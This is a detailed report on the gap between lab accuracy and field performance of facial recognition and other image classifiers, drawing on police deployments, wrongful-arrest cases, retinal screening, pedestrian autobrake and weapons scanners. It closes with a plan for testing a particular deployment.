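In its summary, the force claims four false alerts in 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces scanned", but the 16 deployments listed in its own tables add up to more than twice that many faces. By February 2025, the force had already reported 383,356 match attempts in 38 deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. Perhaps nobody updated the total. The mistake makes the system look worse than it is, because four false alerts in 108,000 faces is one in 27,000, while four in 383,356 would be about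 one in 96,000.

Essex Police attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality images "rather than failures of the live matching process itself". This is a weak defence, because a street camera will always produce some poor images, and a system that raises false alerts on them has failed in the conditions it was bought for.

Other forces draw stronger conclusions from less data. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. By the rule of three, a system with that record could still be wrong in almost 5% of its alerts, and it could also miss most of the people on the watchlist.

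### Western Australia

Western Australia's trial covered 100 deployments at 43 locations. It led to 122 arrests, and officers also spoke to 146 registered sex offenders the system had identified. The force divides the nine incorrect alerts by the number of faces scanned to get 0.00065%, which it describes as "a high level of system accuracy". For an officer responding to an alert, the more relevant figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, about one in 32.

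Western Australia's rate of false alerts per face is almost twice London's, even though its list was much shorter. The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial* puts the list at more than 4,000 people, compared with about 18,000 in London. If false alerts grow in proportion to the list, Western Australia's system would have produced roughly eight times as many per face as London's with a list of the same size. Both forces seem to use NEC's software, judging by a logo in a police video described in Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The difference could be due to the software version, the threshold, the cameras or the way officers classify alerts. Western Australia says only that its threshold is "conservative".

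The force is now evaluating the trial internally. A useful evaluation would include the threshold and an estimate of misses, neither of which is in the published totals.

### Counting the same face twice

The College of Policing defines the false alert rate as a share of the people who pass the cameras, but the logs record the number of faces, and one person can be counted many times. Someone who walks to the shops and back passes twice. Two cameras may each count the same person, and a system that loses a face behind another pedestrian may count it again when it reappears. If the average person is counted four times, the false alert rate per person is four times the published rate per face.

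In Croydon, south London, the police tested cameras fixed to street furniture between October 2025 and March 2026. Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in 24 operations, with one false alert. That is almost 20,000 a day in one town centre, so many shoppers and commuters must have been counted more than once. These 470,000 passes are therefore weaker evidence than passes by 470,000 different people would be, as with the volunteers' repeated walks in the laboratory's street test.

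The estimates of how many faces the cameras capture may also not be comparable from one day to the next. In Wood Green, north London, the estimate was 31,385 faces in just over six hours on 22 May 2026, and 4,324 in just under five hours on 16 September. The number of faces per hour fell by more than 80%, but the system raised about three alerts an hour on both days. A change in how the system counts faces seems at least as likely an explanation as the cameras facing a quieter part of the street in September, which should have reduced the alerts too, unless wanted people were unusually common there. A single false alert would have meant a false alert rate of 0.003% in May and 0.023% in September.

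Police forces cannot easily correct for counting the same person more than once. The 1.38 million faces scanned in Western Australia equal almost half the state's population, but the force deletes the data of everyone who does not trigger an alert, so it cannot tell how many different people it scanned. Deleting the data protects their privacy, but it also means that the published error rate will still be based on the number of faces scanned rather than the number of people.

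## Wrongful arrests and the limits of human review

Live deployments log every alert, but police searches that use a still from a shop or bank camera leave much less on the public record. Many of their known failures came to light only because police arrested the wrong person. These searches usually return a list of candidates without applying a similarity threshold, so human reviewers have to catch the software's mistakes.

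### Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft from a shop. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face recognition match. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes the search step by step, using the *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King* (2024). Williams's lawyers paid King for that report, and he is also a co-author of the study.

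Three stills from the surveillance video had few pixels on the face. A state police analyst noted that the image was poor, but it was still searched against about 49 million driving licence, ID and arrest photographs. Two recognition engines, from ROC and NEC, each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams was ninth on ROC's list. His current licence photograph was also in the database, but ROC's list did not include it, and NEC's list included no photograph of him. The analyst chose the ninth candidate and reported several matching features.

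A detective then put Williams's picture in a line-up of six photographs. According to Williams's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), a security consultant who had not been in the shop during the theft viewed the line-up. The consultant had only watched the same grainy video and already knew that the lead came from face recognition. The consultant picked Williams, and nobody who had seen the thief in person ever identified Williams.

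The search results contained two warning signs. The engines disagreed, and Williams's newer photograph was missing from the list. Bowyer's group uses signs like these to detect that a person is not in the gallery. The disagreement is weak evidence, because the NEC engine dated from about 2011 and ROC's from about 2018. The missing photograph is stronger evidence, although even the right person's pictures can rank low if the probe image is bad enough.

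A test could have revealed the problem in advance. The state police could have gathered equally poor stills of known people, removed some of those people's photographs from the same gallery, searched it with the stills, and counted how often analysts chose a match for someone who was no longer in it.

### Angela Lipps

The software may not have made a mistake in the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. In spring 2025, a woman with a fake ID defrauded banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the ID's photograph through the software, which returned a social media picture of Lipps, according to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

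MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had searched with the surveillance pictures as well as the fake ID. The charging documents then stated that software had identified Lipps as the woman in the surveillance videos, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. But the photo on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it. If the fraudster used a real picture of Lipps, the software matched it correctly, and the only error was concluding that she was the woman in the videos.

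According to the police timeline in Coen's *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (2026), the woman was arrested on 14 July and released on 23 December, just over five months later. She spent part of that time in a Tennessee jail while authorities there dealt with unrelated probation matters. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Fargo denies her allegations and has asked a judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

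Testing the software's accuracy would not have exposed this weakness. Fargo could have found it by sending invented cases through the whole process, from image to warrant request, including one in which the ID showed an innocent stranger. Someone could also have compared Lipps with the surveillance footage. According to her lawsuit, the suspect had a different build, features and tattoos.

### Alvi Choudhury

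In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, where he had never been. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Cognitec software had matched him with CCTV footage of the burglar. The published accounts do not give the similarity score or his rank on the list of possible matches.

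Choudhury, who has a beard, describes the man in the footage as about 18 and clean-shaven. The police had Choudhury's photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021. His solicitor points out in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that the photograph was more than four years old at the time of the burglary.

Thames Valley Police denies that the arrest was unlawful and says officers based it on their own visual assessment after the match. But Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him knew he was not the suspect. He spent almost ten hours in custody. The old photograph may partly explain why officers reached opposite conclusions, since Choudhury at 21 or 22 could well have looked more like an 18-year-old than he does now.

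The National Physical Laboratory's test had already shown that the software produced far more false positives for Asian men than for white men, but that test used only sharp pictures and a gallery much smaller than the full database. A test closer to real use would search the full database with CCTV stills of people who are not in it, and have officers assess the results as they would in a real case.

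### Kimberlee Williams

Sometimes the police do not know which software produced the match. In *more than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an ACLU client. A bank investigator emailed a camera image of a fraudster in Maryland to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with the name of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

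An investigator told police in one county that face recognition had identified a woman, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. The detectives compared the pictures themselves, thought they looked similar and obtained warrants. She spent six months in jail in 2021. The search's accuracy cannot be tested when nobody knows how it was run, but an audit of how search results reach detectives would have found that this information was missing.

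### How a large gallery spoils a line-up

A larger gallery is more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the culprit. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks similar enough to fool a witness. If the culprit is absent, a gallery of 500 people has a 0.5% chance of containing such a lookalike, and a gallery of 24,000 has a 21% chance. A gallery of 49 million would contain about 490 lookalikes. The software ranks faces by similarity, so it puts these lookalikes at the top, and a better algorithm finds them more reliably.

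A face search undermines a later photo line-up. Normally, the police suspect someone because of other evidence and place that person's picture among "fillers", people they know to be innocent. An innocent suspect then has no particular reason to resemble the culprit more than the fillers do. After a face search, the suspect is in the line-up because they look like the culprit. A witness with a good memory may then pick an innocent suspect because theirs is the closest of the six faces. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

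In 2023, Peterson, Jackson and colleagues still listed this effect on eyewitnesses as an open question in *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*. A July 2026 paper, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, reports an experiment on it with 104 participants recruited at the University of Notre Dame, using police mugshots of Black men. For each of eight "suspects", the researchers removed the man's photographs from galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images, then took the most similar remaining face from each gallery.

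Participants first studied a suspect's photograph and sorted eight pictures into those that showed him and those that did not. After a short break, they saw six photographs one at a time: either the suspect or one of the lookalikes, and five fillers. They could also decide that he was not there. The table shows their choices in 622 line-ups:

| Choice | Suspect present | Lookalike from 500 | Lookalike from 5,000 | Lookalike from 24,000 |
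|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect or lookalike | 54.9% | 8.2% | 8.7% | 20.2% |
| One of five fillers | 14.7% | 32.2% | 34.1% | 42.3% |
| Nobody | 30.4% | 59.6% | 57.2% | 37.5% |

Participants were more than twice as likely to choose the lookalike from the largest gallery as either of the others, which makes an identification after a search of that gallery much weaker evidence. They chose the real suspect 6.7 times as often as the lookalike from the smallest gallery, but only 2.7 times as often as the one from the largest. If the police thought a search result was equally likely to be right or wrong, an identification should raise their estimate that it is right to 87% for the smallest gallery, but only to 73% for the largest. If only one in ten search results is right, an identification after a search of the largest gallery raises the probability to 23%.

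Gallery size may not explain the whole effect. Increasing the gallery from 500 to 5,000 images made almost no difference to people's choices. The 24,000 images in the largest gallery also came from a later release of the mugshot collection. The average similarity between suspect and lookalike rose by 0.07 with the first, tenfold increase, then by 0.16 with a further increase of about fivefold, which suggests that the change of source mattered too. The researchers tested the largest gallery only in a second phase, with two replacement suspects.

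The comparison within each line-up is more convincing because it accounts for some participants being more willing than others to pick someone. People picked the lookalike about 1.3 times as often as the average filler with the two smaller galleries, and 2.4 times as often with the largest.

The paper has weaker evidence for its claim that larger galleries also make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 10, was 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 for the three galleries. The difference between the smallest and the largest could easily be due to chance, and the averages include people who chose a filler.

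### How well people match blurred faces

Reviewers often have to compare a clear database photograph with a poor still. Merino and colleagues tested this with 100 untrained people. Each saw the same 320 pairs of mugshots, with one picture intact and the other shrunk until there were between 30 and 5 pixels between the eyes. Half the pairs showed the same man. The researchers chose difficult pairs, as a search would, and gave people 15 seconds for each. They also ran the pairs through ArcFace:

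| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's certainty | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

People's accuracy fell by almost half, while their certainty hardly changed. Merino and colleagues describe accuracy at five pixels as below chance, but they seem to have counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. The certainty score limits how many people can have been unsure, so those who did decide were right at most 51% of the time and were probably guessing. At ten pixels, the same calculation gives at most 66%, so people may still have done somewhat better than chance.

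At 10 to 15 pixels, the software was far more accurate than the people who would be checking it. At five pixels, neither was useful. Merino and colleagues conclude that people outperformed the software at five pixels, but the software's result is strange because it accepted 66% of the different-person pairs and only 19% of the same-person pairs. In the Bowyer group's search experiment, a fixed threshold rejected almost everyone at that resolution.

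People are still unreliable at matching faces when the images are better. Merino and colleagues review the Glasgow Face Matching Test, in which 300 untrained people were right about 90% of the time with clear pictures taken in a single session. Accuracy was 66% in the Kent test, which used photographs taken about nine months apart.

Training seems to help, at least with good images. Merino and colleagues also cite a study by Norell and colleagues, in which 17 forensic experts and 50 students compared studio photographs with surveillance pictures. With the best surveillance images, the experts were right 94% to 99% of the time. That is well above what untrained people achieved in most of the other tests, although those tests used different pictures. With the worst images, the experts' accuracy fell to between 45% and 54%.

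Choosing from a list is also harder than judging one pair. The line-up paper cites an experiment by White and colleagues in which professional examiners chose correctly about 70% of the time from the eight most similar passport photographs in a gallery of over a million. Heyer and colleagues found that examiners missed more correct faces and chose more wrong ones when the list was longer. Their longest list had 100 candidates, and the list on which the analyst found Robert Williams had more than twice as many.

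### Does a human in the loop make up for the errors?

Police forces often answer criticism of the software by saying that a person checks every match. A commentator quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* argues that a simple rule requiring additional confirmation "would probably do the trick". Whether such a rule would work depends on what counts as confirmation. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as the bank records that cleared Lipps, is much more useful than a second look at the same two pictures.

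Suppose an analyst, a detective and a witness each have a 30% chance of mistaking a lookalike for the culprit. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only 2.7% of the time. But they are all looking at the same resemblance, so if it fools one, it will probably fool the others. If they always made the same mistakes, three checks would be no better than one, and the error rate would stay at 30%.

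Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. According to the line-up paper, Clothier and colleagues found that newer algorithms produce lists with more convincing wrong candidates. Examiners were less likely to choose the right person from these lists when that person was present, and less likely to reject every candidate when that person was absent. The Federation of American Scientists says that combining a person's judgement with a more accurate algorithm can give worse results than the algorithm alone.

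Reviewers may also trust a match because a computer produced it, a tendency known as automation bias. In several cases, police made arrests despite obvious contradictions. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect. When a Florida man named Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away, they used the match to dispute his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

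The Federation of American Scientists infers automation bias from cases like these. This is weaker evidence than an experiment in which only some reviewers see the software's suggestion. The cases also leave out reviewers who correctly rejected a match, because a rejected match never leads to a wrongful arrest. In the London trials that Fussey and Murray observed, operators rejected many alerts, but most of the matches they accepted and officers then checked were still wrong.

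Human review is therefore useful but cannot replace other evidence. Merino and colleagues note that combining several people's judgements improves accuracy, though they found no sign that police do this. Combining judgements should work best if each reviewer decides alone, without knowing which candidate the software ranked highest or a colleague chose.

Some US authorities now require police to have more evidence than a face recognition match. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a line-up after a match unless they have other evidence against the suspect. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone on an AI match alone, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for check fraud in 2024, sue the detective.

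### Counting the cases

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number of known US cases at 15 in June. Yu and Wessler name 14 people. Osorio, Jalil Richardson (whom the line-up paper mentions) and Francisco Arteaga (whose four-year detention is in the AI Incident Database) are not on their list and bring the total to 17.

No one can turn these cases into an error rate, because both the number of wrongful arrests and the number of searches are unknown. In Miami, police ran about 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, according to the AI Incident Database. Fewer than 7% of the defendants received notice that police had used face recognition. If only 7% of wrongly arrested people across the country ever found out about the search, 15 known cases would imply more than 200 in total. This calculation is only illustrative, since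 people also learn about searches from their lawyers or from journalists.

The known cases are probably unusual as well. Lipps, Kimberlee Williams and Dillon all lived far from the crime, which made it easier to prove their innocence. Someone who lived two streets away and had been home alone would have found that much harder. An ACLU lawyer quoted by NCJA, a US criminal justice association, says that people arrested after a face search and a line-up often face pressure to plead guilty. If an innocent person pleads guilty, the case is recorded as a success.

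A single well-documented case can prove that a search can go wrong in a particular way. Lipps's case revealed a fault that no accuracy test would have found. But case reports alone can't establish how often arrests are wrong, because 15 cases could come from a system that is wrong once in 100 arrests or once in 10,000.

A settlement with Robert Williams requires Detroit police to review their face recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and tell a prosecutor about any arrest made without independent evidence. Because the review starts from the searches and not from the people who managed to clear their names, it could show how often police in one city made such arrests, though not how often they arrested the wrong person.

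## Field results for other image classifiers

A face search can fail because the image is poor or because the gallery contains a lookalike. Most other image classifiers have no gallery and sort each picture into a few fixed categories, such as healthy or diseased. Their field results therefore show how much can go wrong without a gallery.

### Diabetic eye disease in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retinal specialists. Under its screening programme, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away for grading, which takes up to ten weeks. Google developed software that grades the pictures in minutes.

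In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested the software on about 25,000 stored photographs from the programme. The software found 96.8% of cases of moderate or worse disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 95.6% of the other images (its specificity). The programme's graders found 73.4% of the cases.

These figures leave out 4,595 photographs, 15% of the total, that the software or the local grader considered ungradable. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the software's score. The answer key may have inflated it too, because specialists mainly reviewed images on which the software and the local grader disagreed, so a mistake they both made usually counted as correct. After checking a sample of the agreed cases, the researchers estimated that a full review would have put the software's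 sensitivity at 86.2%, more than ten percentage points lower.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the software at 11 Thai clinics. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, and nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures. The software also needed an internet connection, and one nurse said a slow one had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

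The reported losses were therefore mainly refusals to grade images and extra work. Neither affects a sensitivity figure that covers only graded images, but a patient whose image is refused may go undiagnosed if they cannot take another day off work.

A later study measured accuracy in the clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, screened 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The table compares their results with the stored-image test and with a study in India, using sight-threatening disease in all three:

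| Study | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ungradable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, 2019 | Stored | 93.6% | 98.2% | 15%, excluded |
| Thailand, 2022 | Taken in clinics during the study | 91.4% | 95.4% | Among the reasons for referring 31.5% of patients |
| India, 2025 | Random sample from routine use | 95.9% | 94.9% | About 21% |

The fall in sensitivity between the two Thai studies is within the margin of error, but the increase in false positives, from 1.8% to 4.6% of patients without sight-threatening disease, is too large to be due to chance. The lenient answer key in the first study may explain part of that increase. The software still found more cases than the specialists who graded the same clinic images, who found 84.8%.

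### A system that held up in India

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) evaluated Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy after it had screened about 600,000 patients in India (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*). They drew a random sample of about 400 images each quarter and had three specialists grade each image. The final sample covered 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The software correctly graded 97.0% of severe cases. It graded the other four as moderate, which was still enough for a referral.

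Under the clinics' procedure for bad pictures, staff took up to three photographs of each eye. If none was usable, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried again. They referred anyone whose image the software still could not grade.

The software rejected 20.9% of the sampled images, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, while the specialists rejected 13.1%. The software rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60. Google's team had made the quality check strict to protect the accuracy of the grades.

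The published figures imply that the software gave no grade for about 12 of the 146 patients with severe disease. If the clinics had treated a missing grade as a negative result, the software would have caught about 89% of severe cases counting only those it graded as severe, or 92% counting those it graded as moderate too. The high accuracy therefore depended partly on what staff did when the software gave no grade.

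The study has some weaknesses. Many of its authors worked for Google, and it excluded images the three specialists could not agree on, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. But its random sample included patients the software had cleared, so the researchers could count misses, which a police log of alerts does not record.

Other products have done much worse in India. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports a comparison of several products, made to choose one for public clinics. The products' sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and their specificity from 14.3% to 96.0%. The product with the best overall accuracy found only 68.3% of cases.

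A new camera and a new setting can also reduce accuracy. *Evaluation of a Community-Based AI-Assisted Visual Impairment Screening Model* (2026) describes software that detects visual impairment from retinal photographs. In development, it scored a random impaired case above a random unimpaired one 94.2% of the time. On 421 images taken in the community with a different camera, that fell to 85.3%, even though the developers had adapted the model. To detect 80% of the impaired cases in the community images, the software had to wrongly flag 31% of the unimpaired ones.

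Image quality also depends on who takes the picture. MDedge describes a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. All the operators had received training, but some pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains.

### Pedestrian detection after dark

Many cars brake automatically when they detect a pedestrian. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, first rated these systems in daylight. By 2021, nearly half of the systems it tested earned the top rating, "superior".

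IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes researcher Jessica Cicchino's study of nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes. Cars with a pedestrian crash avoidance system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without one. The odds of a pedestrian crash were 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower under artificial light, but no lower on unlit roads at night. The systems also made no difference on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. A rating from daylight tests was therefore little guide to how a system would perform in the dark, when three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

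These percentages are not detection rates, because drivers without the system also brake for pedestrians. But crash records include misses, because a collision usually leads to a report whether or not the car detected anyone. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system could not affect, to allow for differences in driving, according to its abstract.

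Track tests support the view that darkness makes pedestrian autobrake perform worse. IIHS repeated its daylight test in the dark with eight small SUVs. Performance generally fell from "superior" to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. The one car that relied only on radar did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but it had been the worst in daylight. In August 2022, IIHS introduced an official night test, and only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

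Carmakers have since improved their systems for avoiding pedestrians. The US motoring association AAA (2025) drove 2024 and 2025 models at a pedestrian dummy at 25 mph. According to AAA's fact sheet, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night tests, up from none in 2019.

The night test also had a gap, because its dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. In a study described by Carrier Management (2025), IIHS dressed an adult dummy in black, white and reflective clothing. Zino (2025) reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs, despite having the second-highest night rating, "advanced". The CR-V did not slow at all for reflective strips, which people wear so that drivers will see them. The Subaru Forester, rated "superior", avoided all but one collision. The ratings ranked the two cars correctly but gave little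 indication of how often the CR-V would fail.

AAA's tests also gave mixed results for high-visibility clothing. In daylight, cars avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy wearing it. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### Aerial images

*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes software that grades building damage in drone images. Manzini, Perali and Murphy tested it on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data, which is harder than testing on new images of disasters in that data. It scored 0.554 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms across five damage grades. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.175.

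In 2024, Florida used the software after Hurricanes Debby and Helene, and it graded 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drone team at Dekle Beach had a poor wireless connection and shrank its images before sending them. Each pixel covered about 25 cm of ground, compared with less than 2 cm in the sharpest images from the same hurricane. The researchers judged the software's results invalid and withheld them.

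When the researchers later ran the full-resolution images, 82.6% of the damage grades changed. In a separate comparison, correcting misplaced building outlines changed 39.1% of the grades. These percentages match 38 and 18 out of 46, the number of outlines the researchers corrected, so both probably come from a very small sample.

The researchers did not check which version of a changed grade was right, so a change is not necessarily an error. Their paper on the deployment still describes the 39.1% as a loss of performance. Without a field accuracy score, nobody can tell whether the 0.554 also applied in the field. The documented problems were withheld results, manual corrections and a delay of about a day while the images reached the researchers.

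The same project's software for damaged roads shows why misses can be worse than false alarms. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), emergency workers immediately inspected any damage the software reported but largely ignored roads it marked as clear. They would therefore soon discover a false alarm but might not notice a missed washout.

The evidence for a more dramatic military example is much weaker, because it comes from a talk and not a published test. Air Force general Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile viewed from an oblique angle. On images of several missiles viewed from nearly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). The sensor and the number of missiles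 also changed, so the viewing angle may not be the only cause.

### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

In 2024, New York police tried AI weapons scanners from the company Evolv at 20 subway stations. The scanners gave 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.29%, according to Newsday. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that they also found 12 knives, though the police would not say whether the knives were illegal. About 91% of the alerts were therefore false. At the same rate of false alarms per scan, a million riders would set off about 43,000.

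The pilot did not measure how often the scanners missed guns. Sommerfeldt points out in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways* that riders could refuse the scan and enter through another turnstile. Anyone with a gun could therefore easily avoid it. The mayor's office told amNY that the scanners had deterred people from bringing guns. That is possible, but the scanners would also have found no guns if nobody was carrying one or if they missed them. Police could have tested for misses by sending officers through with concealed, unloaded guns.

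It is also unclear whether the scanners did worse in the subway than in earlier tests. Fortune (2024) reported that critics had accused Evolv of doctoring software test results. The case is therefore evidence of a high false alarm rate in use, but not of a gap between test and field performance.

### Which lessons carry over

Several problems with face recognition tests also affect tests of classifiers that have no gallery. Leaving out unreadable images can raise the scores of both retinal software and face recognisers, and an average over all conditions can hide a failure in the dark. When the target is rare, many of any system's alerts are wrong. Only 3.7% of the Indian patients had severe disease, so about half of the retinal software's "severe" grades were wrong, even though its specificity was 96.4%.

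Other problems come from searching a gallery of faces. A longer watchlist raises the risk of a false positive for every passer-by, whereas screening more patients does not change any one patient's risk. A face search may also rely on old reference photographs, and it can pick out a lookalike who then appears in a police line-up. Retinal software has neither problem. A false alarm from a weapons scanner delays the person who walked through it, but a false match in a face search can lead police to someone hundreds of miles away.

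Face recognition is easier to test than medical image classification in one respect, because testers who recruit volunteers know whether two photographs show the same person. Specialists can disagree about whether a retina shows moderate disease, so testers of a medical classifier also have to establish how reliable their reference diagnoses are.

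## Designing a test for a particular deployment

A tester who recruits volunteers still has to decide what images to use, how many people to recruit and what result would rule out a product. The plan below is for a police force that wants to check people seen on street cameras against a watchlist. A force that searches with stills from shop cameras can follow most of it, using past search images instead of street video.

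### Describe the images first

The force should begin with raw video from its own cameras, at the sites and hours it intends to cover. The system's saved faces are a poor substitute because they leave out every face the software failed to detect. Someone then marks all the faces in a sample of frames and records for each one:

- the inter-eye distance in pixels
- the length of any motion blur, compared with that distance
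- how far the head is turned or bowed
- what covers the face, if anything
- shadow, glare and overall brightness

About 385 faces are enough to estimate how common any one condition is to within 5 percentage points, provided the faces are independent, so the frames should come from many different hours. A draft of ISO's general testing standard (2019) also lists the sensor, the user interface and people's behaviour among the factors that affect performance.

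The force can then write down the range of conditions that the test will cover. For example, the range might be faces with at least 24 pixels between the eyes, turned by up to 45 degrees, in daylight or under street lamps, with a watchlist of up to 2,500. (If Essex Police's 60-pixel minimum refers to the width of the face, it equals about 24 pixels between the eyes.) The force also needs to report how many passers-by fall outside the range. If 30% do, and the system misses all of them but finds 89% of the rest, it finds only 62% overall.

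People who hide their faces need a separate test. The edition of the general standard published by ISO (2021) does not cover people who deliberately try to defeat a system, but someone wanted by the police has a reason to try. Another group of volunteers could wear caps and look at the ground, and the force could report their results separately.

### Decide in advance what counts as a pass

A tester who sees the results before choosing the criteria can nearly always find one that the product meets. ISO's (2024) standard on demographic differences therefore requires a written plan before the test. The plan must specify the groups, the error rates, the size of difference that matters and the target sample size. The standard doesn't set a maximum acceptable difference, but regulators and buyers can.

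A good pass rule requires the test to rule out an unacceptable error rate. The National Physical Laboratory used a weaker rule for Corsight. At a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000, it considered the software equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Its results at this setting imply a false alert rate of 0.083% for Black women, just under the police guideline of 0.1%, but the standard error is as large as the estimate, so the true rate could easily be above the guideline. The software would therefore have failed the stricter rule. With a watchlist of 1,800 it would probably have passed, since even ten times the rate estimated for that size would be within the guideline.

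The College of Policing's guideline is that false alerts should be below 1 in 1,000 in most scenarios. This is a loose limit for a busy street, since it would allow 30 false alerts in a day with 30,000 passers-by. London's log for most of 2026 has 17 false alerts in total.

A stop rule should therefore depend on how the system normally performs. Jennings reports four false alerts in Essex's first 76 deployments. At that rate, three or more false alerts in a given block of ten deployments would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the third would be a reasonable point to stop and investigate. Misses need a stop rule too, but the force has to schedule regular checks with volunteers to find them, because nobody notices them in ordinary use.

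The tester should also choose the match threshold using one group of people and measure the error rates on another. Otherwise, the threshold will be tuned to the test volunteers, and the measured error rates will be too low.

### Shorten the list with benchmarks

Benchmarks help buyers reject weak products with little effort. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief for US legislators, recommends that police buy only from vendors with high accuracy in NIST's tests, and then test further. It adds that the best algorithm makes seven times as many errors on webcam-quality pictures as on high-quality ones. A buyer should therefore look at results for the image set most similar to its own sample.

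The threshold used in a benchmark matters as much as the images. When Essex Police chose Corsight, the vendor supplied NIST results from 2022 with false match rates between 0.05% for white women and 0.11% for Black women. NIST had set the threshold to give a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 for white men. With a watchlist of 2,000, the usual formula implies that a system at that threshold would raise a false alert for about 86% of passers-by. No force could use such a setting on a street, so the small differences between groups in the NIST results are weak evidence of how groups would differ at the much stricter setting that Essex uses.

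### Replay video from the site

The next step is to film volunteers at the site and run each shortlisted product on the same video, with and without the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist.

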